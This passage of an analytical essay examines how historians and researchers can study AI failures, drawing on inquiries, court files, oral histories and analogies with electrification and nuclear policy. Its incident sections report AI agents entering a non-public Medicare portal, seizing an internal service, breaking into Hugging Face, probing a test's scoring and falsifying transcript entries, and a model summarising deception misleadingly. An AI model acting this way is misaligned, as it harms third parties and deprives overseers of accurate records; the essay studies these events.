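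All of Kroll and colleagues' examples are disasters. An earlier version of the work, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2024), had a longer list that included an Italian dam disaster and the 2008 financial crash, but no near-misses or successes. Someone who studies only disasters can't tell how often ignored warnings lead to them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chemical plants have a disaster, and investigators find an ignored warning in the files of all 10. If 900 of the other 990 plants also have one in their files, a plant with an ignored warning has about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If only 90 of them do, the chance is 10 per cent.

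The Challenger case gives some reason to suspect that ignored warnings are common. NASA knew that the failure of any one of more than 700 parts could be catastrophic, and it flew with "acceptable risks" in many parts that never caused an accident. Inquiries also look for warnings, and they are likely to find some in a large archive.

This bias affects some of Kroll and colleagues' claims more than others. Studying a particular disaster is a sensible way to show that it was foreseeable, provided the researcher guards against hindsight. But to show that organisations would have far fewer disasters if they acted on known hazards, the researcher also needs to study organisations that ignored warnings and came to no harm, and organisations that acted on warnings. Sagan's near-accidents and Vaughan's later study of air traffic control each provide part of that comparison. Vaughan's biographical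 note in Vaughan (2024) calls the air traffic control study her "negative case" because controllers mostly get it right.

An AI company could take every hazard its staff wrote down before a product's launch and check two years later which ones had caused harm, instead of starting from the AI incidents of 2026 and looking back for warnings. The results would help it decide which warnings to act on first, since no company can act on all of them.

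Kroll and colleagues draw three lessons for AI. Organisations should get better at recognising, discussing and analysing risks. They should be able to trace who is responsible for each requirement. And engineers should treat social and organisational problems as central to their work.

The NASA records support the first and third lessons better than the second. NASA could trace almost everything because people at each level of the launch review had signed the review's documents. These signatures greatly helped Vaughan ten years later, but they didn't stop the launch.

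Traceability might have done more good at Uber, whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The backup driver had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Raji and Dobbe (2024) report in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that managers could check recordings of drivers' behavior but rarely did. US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's staff neglected safety procedures, so an auditor who checked only whether staff followed the rules would have found the problem. The same auditor would probably have passed NASA, where staff did follow the procedures.

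## Inquiries, court files and oral histories as sources on AI failures

Researchers rarely have legal powers like those of the commission whose files Vaughan used. People they want to interview can refuse, skip a question or remember events in a flattering way without penalty. A court or public inquiry can order an organisation to hand over its emails, then question the people who wrote them under oath. It can therefore check testimony against the emails, for example by making a manager who says she first heard about a fault in March explain a message about it that she answered the previous October.

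Compelled evidence is therefore unusually useful for establishing who knew what, and when. But it has its own distortions, because witnesses prepare with lawyers, and people who may face charges can usually decline to give answers that would incriminate them.

### Three government scandals

In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI. Horizon had bugs, but when it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office treated its figures as proof and blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. The chairman of the public inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

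The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. One phase examined what senior executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's problems and when, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The inquiry concluded in the first volume of its report that the Post Office's bosses should have known that the system was faulty. This is easier to prove than that they did know, because it only requires showing that the warnings were available to them.

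In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known about bugs and had not told the courts. A few weeks later Clarke wrote again because he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems. The convicted subpostmasters' lawyers did not see his first letter until the appeals seven years later.

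The inquiry is unfinished. In June 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the final report would appear in September at the earliest, and that even September was unlikely. The police were waiting for the report before recommending charges. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also announced an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

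Australia's even simpler Robodebt scheme spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost his job, the calculation gave him A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had truthfully reported no income, so the government demanded its benefits back. The scheme wrongly took A$721 million from people between 2016 and 2020, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*. It used only basic arithmetic, although newspapers often call it an AI scandal.

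A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Officials nevertheless told ministers that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay further compensation after claimants reopened their case using evidence the commission had uncovered.

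The Dutch childcare-benefits affair came closest to involving AI. From 2013 the tax authority used an algorithm that relied on statistical patterns in its data to flag parents as possible fraudsters. One of its inputs was whether a parent had a second nationality. AI as Normal Technology blames the algorithm for the wrongful accusation of 30,000 parents, which overstates its role. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and applied the law so strictly that a family could lose a year's benefit over a small error. Many of those families would have had debts even without the algorithm.

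In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the Dutch benefits office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards one such group and should compensate them. Parliament did not receive her memo until October 2020. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned three months later.

In all three countries, a lawyer advising the organisation had described the problem in writing years before the public knew about it. Freedom-of-information laws often exempt legal advice and internal opinions, so an ordinary request would probably not have produced these documents. Researchers might not have learned of them through interviews either, unless one of the few people who had read them chose to mention them.

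### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Much of what is known about the government's response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by date. The table combines that chronology with reports of the announcement and the hearing.

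| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
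| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, rate the impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
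| 23 November | The minister releases the messages |

The agent got in on 18 June, American time, and the email arrived on 10 September, Australian time. Counting from one date to the other gives 84 days. In eastern Australian time, the agent got in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, so the gap was 83 days. One day hardly matters over that period, but the same mistake could reverse the order of two events a few hours apart, and "who knew first" sometimes depends on that order.

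The gap also has two parts that need different explanations. For up to 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and after finding out it waited at least another 29 days to tell the government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the hearing the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This admission is more believable than the apology because it was awkward to make.

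Kwon's explanation for the delay is harder to check. The released messages are the government's, so they cover what happened after OpenAI's email arrived. OpenAI's messages between 12 August and 10 September would show whether its staff were still establishing facts or waiting for permission, but the hearing did not produce them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

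The documents reveal more about the government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister complained OpenAI had taken "way too long", yet his own office did not hear for nine days after the email. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia texted that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The next day someone from the minister's office texted to suggest bringing in Australia's AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The minister's formal briefing on 18 September described a low-impact incident with no regulatory implications.

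### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published another.

Most of the public record of warnings inside OpenAI comes from the company's report. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained control of an internal service, so the responders took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.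 Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and made it public the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Both descriptions fit the dates. Hindsight is a fair defence for the late-May observation, which might have looked like a curiosity, but a weaker one for 27 June, when people looked at the activity and decided to let it continue.

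OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. This could have happened in at least two ways. The team that noticed the messages in May may never have told those leaders, or the leaders may have heard about the messages and considered them routine, which would be closer to normalization of deviance. Process tracing would start with whatever that team wrote in May and the list of recipients. OpenAI has published neither, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

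The outside report cannot settle who at OpenAI knew what, so OpenAI's own account is the only source on that question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, all about the models, the test and what the agents did. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, and the three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

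The second report is a real check on the first's account of the agents, and it differs on an important point, the reason for the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. If they are right, removing the answers from the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

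Wijk and colleagues are also frank about the conditions they worked under. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except a general description of the terms, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Unlike the judge who chaired the Horizon inquiry, who did not need the Post Office to invite him back, Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some decisions about wording, but not their conclusions.

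The investigators' sources would be strange to most historians. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it. When OpenAI replaced the affected service in early July, it wiped the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before then, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

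Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It was unreliable, and in one case it described an agent's plainly deceptive act so mildly that the summary was misleading. They did not catch it lying but could not rule this out. A different company's model would at least not have been analysing an attack it took part in.

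The best-supported facts are those that two organisations recorded separately. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face published its own account in July, about a month before OpenAI's report, and one of its writers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's records are good evidence of what happened to its computers but poor evidence of the agent's motives.

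### Emails from a lawsuit

Lawsuits can reveal internal messages that a company leaves out of its reports. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, sued it for moving away from its non-profit origins. The public record of the case includes emails between the founders from OpenAI's early years, extracts from co-founder Greg Brockman's private notes, and sworn testimony from another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever testified about a long memo criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive, that he had sent to board members before they briefly removed Altman in 2023.

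A historian of OpenAI's founding can use these emails much as Vaughan used NASA's charts, because their writers did not know how things would turn out. But lawyers selected the emails to support each side's claims about promises, money and control, and a private note quoted in a legal argument may read quite differently beside the pages around it. The full exhibit is therefore more useful than the sentence quoted in the brief. The dispute also limits what becomes public, because neither side had much reason to bring up an alert that somebody ignored during a test unless it helped to show that a promise had been broken.

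### An oral history of the people in charge

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, calls itself an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs, points out that oral historians have traditionally recorded people far from power, such as steelworkers and coalminers, because official archives left them out. Patel instead interviewed the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, along with prominent researchers.

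The book draws on more than a hundred recorded conversations. Its great strength is that Patel's guests, unlike most people who give oral histories, were talking about events that had not happened yet. Patel asked when AI would match human abilities in general, and the guests gave dates from 2025 to 2040, though some refused to answer. Historians will be able to check these answers against anything the guests later claim to have expected.

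The book loses some of this because Patel groups short excerpts by theme. A remark appears beside others from different conversations, perhaps years apart, and readers have to go back to the original podcasts for context. The reviewer, who admires Patel's interviews and looks to them for guidance, also notes that well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are absent. The book is therefore a good source on what one group of insiders believed, or at least were willing to say in recorded interviews, but a poor one on how widely others shared those beliefs.

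It is also more about ideas than events. Patel has never worked for an AI company and has the technical training to question his guests closely, but he rarely raises controversies, which the reviewer thinks is partly why they trust him. A history of a failure would need interviews with less famous people. Whoever was on call at OpenAI on 27 June could explain what the alert looked like and what it would have taken to stop the run. That person may be under a confidentiality agreement, and memories of the day are already mixing with what has been published since.

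### What will be left to read

Unlike NASA, AI companies are private and mostly decide for themselves which records to keep, but some of their correspondence survives in other people's files. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), released an email marked "commercially confidential" in which OpenAI told the government in advance about its plans for an Australian office. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* prepared a minister for a meeting with Kwon about projects and investment. Such papers show what a company wanted from a government and what it chose to tell officials, but seldom what the company's staff disagreed about.

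Public statements can change too. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how OpenAI and others revised their accounts of the incident as they learned more. He argues that this is fine as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the organisation knew at each stage. Someone who saves only the final version loses that information.

OpenAI says it hired outside experts to assist its lawyers. This is normal after a serious incident, but it can also give a company grounds for withholding the experts' working papers from a court. The company then chooses what to publish from evidence that outsiders may never see. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A log that staff fill in at the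 time would be much harder to tidy up afterwards than a report.

The model that drove most of the attack can also serve as a record, since a researcher could put it back in the same situation and see what it did. OpenAI has encrypted it and restricted access, which is sensible given what it can do, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it.

Companies may keep enormous amounts of data and still lose the record of an important decision. Information Age reported that Kwon's company was using around 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Nearly all of that data probably records what agents did. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue might take up a few lines in a staff chat, and many companies delete old chats automatically.

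## Arguing from the history of earlier technologies

Historians can also study AI without company records, by comparing it with older technologies. These comparisons have three main purposes: forecasting how quickly organisations will adopt AI, finding policies that worked before, and, less often, correcting a familiar story about the past that recurs in arguments about AI. A comparison that suits one purpose may be useless for another. For example, the history of electric motors shows how slowly factories change, but it is little help in working out how to keep a weapon from spreading.

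### Why electric factories took forty years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had bought many computers, but productivity (the amount they produced from a given quantity of labour and equipment) was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered that much the same had happened with electricity.

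The first power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in the United States, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the motors' share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For some three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Over the next ten years the difference was more than 5 per cent a year.

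*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factory system that owners had to change first. One engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and when the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

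The first factory owners to buy large electric motors used them to turn their existing shafts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work did not change. Engineers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. Owners could now build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

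Most owners waited, because their old factories still worked and replacing them would have lost money. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, and owners had to learn how to run them.

David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the rise in productivity growth. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages were as widespread as electricity and could also explain it. Better evidence for electricity is that industries that electrified more also tended to get more out of their buildings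 and equipment.

In an earlier version of the argument, David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and electricity would have "many limitations" if taken very literally. Pethokoukis (2023) points out in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that the surge in American productivity in the 1990s made David look prescient. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David later answered sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common.

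One good forecast doesn't establish how long such delays last. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power's gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The cause of this delay was different, in that the industries that used steam early on were a small part of the economy. According to the IMF, computers produced gains faster than steam had. But any trend toward shorter delays, from 60 years for steam to 40 for electricity and about 25 for the microprocessor, depends on dating computing from the microprocessor. Counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, computing's delay was about 50 years.

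### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw on this history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a tool they can keep under control, not as a separate species or a coming superintelligence. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

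Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Researchers develop a language model, and a company turns it into a code editor. Then individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people come to expect software tailored to each of them. A better model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but it does much less for the last, because organisations have to change who does what and legislatures may have to change the law. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

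This makes the theory hard to test by watching new models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should not adopt their view because a model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. That position is consistent, but it means the evidence has to come from organisations. If large numbers of hospitals, law firms and factories reorganised their work around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

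Its best-known critic is the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. He thinks the argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs even better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the technology. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

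Their reply works better for some bottlenecks than for others. An AI system cannot pass a law or make an owner write off a building that still earns money. But David also blamed the delay on a shortage of people who knew how to design an electric factory, and a capable enough AI could supply that kind of knowledge, including how to reorganise an office around AI.

Other critics focus on the essay's appeal or its title. *AI is not normal technology*, posted in 2026, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about whether hospitals change slowly. A largely admiring review in Jotwell, which publishes legal scholars' comments on recent work, predicts that readers will misunderstand the word "normal". It also points out that the case against new AI safety laws does not extend to laws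 against harms already happening, such as deepfakes.

### Counting users, firms and hours

Current figures seem to support both sides.

| What somebody counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Power for factory machinery that came from electric motors, United States | Under 5% in 1899, just over 50% in 1919 |
| Firms using AI, United States, on one Census Bureau question | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 |
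| People using ChatGPT in a week, worldwide | 1.2 billion in September 2026 |
| Working hours in which people used generative AI, United States | 0.5 to 3.5% in Narayanan's slides, which are more than a year old |

ChatGPT has an enormous number of users for a product less than four years old. It reached 100 million in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading much into this early growth, noting that ChatGPT had only 200 million users a year later. They concluded that it had run out of curious early adopters, but the number of users has since risen sixfold.

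Their claim that deployment is not diffusion is better supported. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in a week counts as a weekly user. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors in a survey said they used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The reasoning models are also a counterexample, because their use rose dramatically when ChatGPT began selecting them automatically, without users having to learn anything.

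The share of firms using AI is rising more slowly, partly because a person can open a free chatbot at any time, while a firm usually needs a budget and someone to approve the purchase. The Census figure also covers only one country and counts a bakery the same as a car maker. Some firms that answer no may have staff who use AI without telling anyone, as many English clinicians did with unofficial scribes.

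Even so, the Census figure rose by four percentage points in eight months, or about six points a year. Electric motors gained a little over two points a year between 1899 and 1919. The AI rate is almost three times as high, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. A firm can count as an AI user if one department uses AI for one task, while a factory that installed one small motor added only that motor's horsepower to the total.

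Working hours are a closer equivalent to horsepower, and by that measure AI was recently about where electric motors were in 1899. Unlike horsepower, though, a survey of hours will increasingly understate how much work agents do as they improve. If an agent finishes in five minutes a job that used to take a day, the survey records only five minutes of AI use.

None of these figures measures reorganisation, which was what mattered in David's account. Researchers could ask firms in a survey whether they had abolished a job, merged two departments or changed the order of a process because of AI. Until somebody does that regularly, the figures can show that access to AI has spread very quickly, but not how far organisations have reorganised around it.

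### Looking for policies that worked

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser look for lessons about governing AI in American attempts to manage nuclear secrets, genetic engineering and the lie detector.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov noticed that American papers on fission had thinned out. He took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously. After the war, American law made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. The authorities used this secrecy against scientists lobbying for civilian control, and Soviet spies had already obtained nuclear secrets.

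Aidinoff and Kaiser say that excessive secrecy arguably sped up the arms race. Kurchatov's reaction is good evidence that a sudden silence can reveal what it is meant to hide. Any AI company that abruptly stops publishing on a subject runs the same risk. It is harder to know whether secrecy sped up the arms race, because fuller publication might have helped Soviet physicists even more.

The public helped set the rules for genetic engineering, although people often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting as proof that scientists can govern their own risky research. At the meeting, held in California that February, biologists proposed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. In June 1976, on the evening the government announced guidelines based on those proposals, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether the research should take place in his city at all.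 A local board met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted its own rules, after residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections that went beyond the federal requirements.

Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that this relied on public trust, and that public participation was essential to that trust. They also mention six other towns and cities that worked out local rules, including Bloomington, Indiana, which did not become a comparable centre. Having Harvard and MIT therefore probably mattered more than having an ordinance. Still, Cambridge is a counterexample to the claim that strict local rules drive an industry away.

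Oversight of the lie detector worked in the courts but failed elsewhere. A federal court refused to admit its results as evidence in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method. Employers had no such rule, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million tests a year for jobs. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same pattern. Medical chatbots could too, if regulators check those that hospitals buy but not those that patients use at home.

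They conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough, that people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated. Their three cases fit these conclusions but include no technology whose makers policed themselves successfully, so readers can't judge how rare that is.

Some advocates of an international agreement on AI look to the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control uranium and all dangerous nuclear plants, and inspect countries for secret work. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

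The dispute suggests that the order of steps in an agreement matters, because each government would have had to give something up before it could be sure of the other. It does not show that rival powers cannot jointly control a powerful technology. Even the conclusion about order may be too strong, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and might have rejected any sequence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went better. Most countries agreed to do without nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, although the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. Someone planning an AI treaty would learn more from comparing the two cases than from either alone. They would also need to consider that inspectors can weigh uranium, while a copy of an AI model fits on a few disks.

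### Familiar stories about cars and bombs

People who work on AI safety often compare it to road safety. They usually argue that cars were dangerous until engineers designed seatbelts and governments made rules, so AI also needs safer design and regulation. Some researchers also consider other histories of the road, including that of the *Green Book*, which from 1936 listed hotels, restaurants and garages that would serve Black motorists in the segregated United States. Seatbelts did not help drivers who could not safely stop for the night, and crash statistics did not record that danger.

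These researchers argue that people who live with a danger know things about it that designers don't, and that communities need their own ways of staying safe when official measures fall short. The *Green Book* is strong evidence for both claims. It also shows the limits of self-help, because the guide helped people avoid hostile businesses but could not make those businesses serve them, which took the civil rights movement and a federal law in 1964. Their example of transport workers in parts of Latin America, who honour La Virgen del Carmen as their patron saint, is harder to weigh. The custom shows that the workers think the roads are dangerous, but not that it reduces the danger.

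*Strange Stability*, a 2026 essay by Matias on the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes how Wilson went through scientists' private letters, records and receipts. He found that experts were advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. These experts differ from the familiar hero of nuclear history, the independent scientist who warns the public.

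In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* against a missile-defence system, and it became a model for later scientist-activists. According to Wilson, their submitted draft had supported the system, and editors steered them to the opposite conclusion. The activists who admired them did not know that both men had contracts with weapons makers.

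Matias, who studies technology's effects on communities, warns that whoever defines words such as "safety" and "alignment" can steer the debate about AI, as experts once did with "stability". When insiders issue warnings, he advises asking who pays them. He admits that his own calls for independent evaluation of AI are also arguments for jobs for people like him.

It is sensible to ask who pays an expert, but the answer doesn't settle whether the expert is right. A missile defence can be a bad idea whether or not the physicist who says so also works for Boeing. Bethe and Garwin even published a conclusion that went against the interests of the people paying them.

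Matias explains that he read Wilson's book with a bingo card of topics that also fit debates about AI. The card leaves out the differences, at least one of which matters here. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so policymakers have had to rely on experts' speculation about the next one, while hundreds of millions of people use AI every week and outsiders can study what happens to them.

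### A test for analogies

AI resembles almost any earlier technology in some way, so a resemblance alone is weak evidence that AI will follow the same course. A better test is to name the mechanism that supposedly worked in the past and will work again, list the differences that could stop it from working with AI, and then look for cases where the same mechanism should have operated but things turned out otherwise.

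The comparison with electric factories holds up fairly well on the first part. The mechanism is that a new technology pays off fully only after owners rebuild the workplace around it, and they delay rebuilding while the old workplace still earns money. The hospital studies show part of this happening with AI. Sepsis Watch gave nurses a new job, and the breast radiologists had no time to investigate their software's marks.

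AI differs from earlier factory technologies in important ways. A company can install an AI system over the internet without rebuilding its premises. A new firm can organise itself around AI from its first day for little more than the price of some laptops, whereas a rival to an old steam-powered factory had to build a factory. If these AI-based firms take customers from older ones, AI can spread without the older firms changing. This could happen quickly in advertising or software. It is much less likely in courts and public hospitals, where new firms cannot take over the work in the same way.

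Diesel locomotives went the other way. American railways replaced their steam engines with a smaller number of diesels without supplying any less transport. A diesel could pull the same trains along the same tracks, so far less had to change around it. AI products also differ in how much has to change around them. A scribe that drafts notes fits into an ordinary appointment, while a system that decides which patients see a doctor first affects almost everyone's work.

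Some technologies never prove worth the investment. Steam, electricity and computers appear in these arguments because they succeeded. In AI's own history, companies bought many expert systems and then abandoned them within a few years.

After these checks, the analogy supports a more modest forecast than "decades", and we can't infer a number of years from it. AI should take longest to show results where its benefits depend on reorganising work in institutions that new competitors can't replace, and much less time elsewhere.

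Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, take a similar approach to the question of how long any productivity gains will last. They ask what class of innovation AI belongs to, rather than comparing it to a single earlier technology. Some inventions, such as the light bulb, raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep raising it because people keep finding new uses for them. Inventions that improve the process of inventing also keep raising it. The IMF thinks AI probably belongs to both of the last two classes. If so, factory electrification is at best half of the right comparison, because motors were not used to design better motors.

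### The objection that AI has no precedent

Some critics reject all such comparisons. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens advanced AI to a new humanlike form of life, the first that people would have faced since the Neanderthals died out. It argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison once machines replace brains as well as muscles. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, by contrast, thinks that the belief that AI is unprecedented may be wrong, and that it has already shaped investment and government policy.

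The objection is probably right that AI is unlike earlier machines, since none of them could hold a conversation and also write software. But most of the historical evidence is about the people around a new machine. A hospital that buys an AI system has the same budget committee, insurers and unions as when it bought its last scanner, and there are plenty of precedents for how they behave.

This answer depends on people continuing to make the decisions. If a company let AI systems choose its suppliers, rewrite its procedures and manage its remaining staff, habits and committees would slow it down much less, and the history of how people reorganise factories would be a poor guide to what it did next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, but they also recommend it. If companies hand over control anyway because it is profitable, the forecast of slow change loses much of its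 support.

A lack of precedent would also count against forecasts of sudden transformation, because they would have no track record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. His predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and they report that he conceded this on a podcast with one of them. He is only one forecaster, but getting the technology largely right did not enable him to predict what people would do.

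## How field studies compare with trials, usage logs and mass interviews

How people use AI is hard to predict and to measure. Software development is a good place to compare the methods, because researchers have timed developers, surveyed them, watched them work and analysed logs from their tools.

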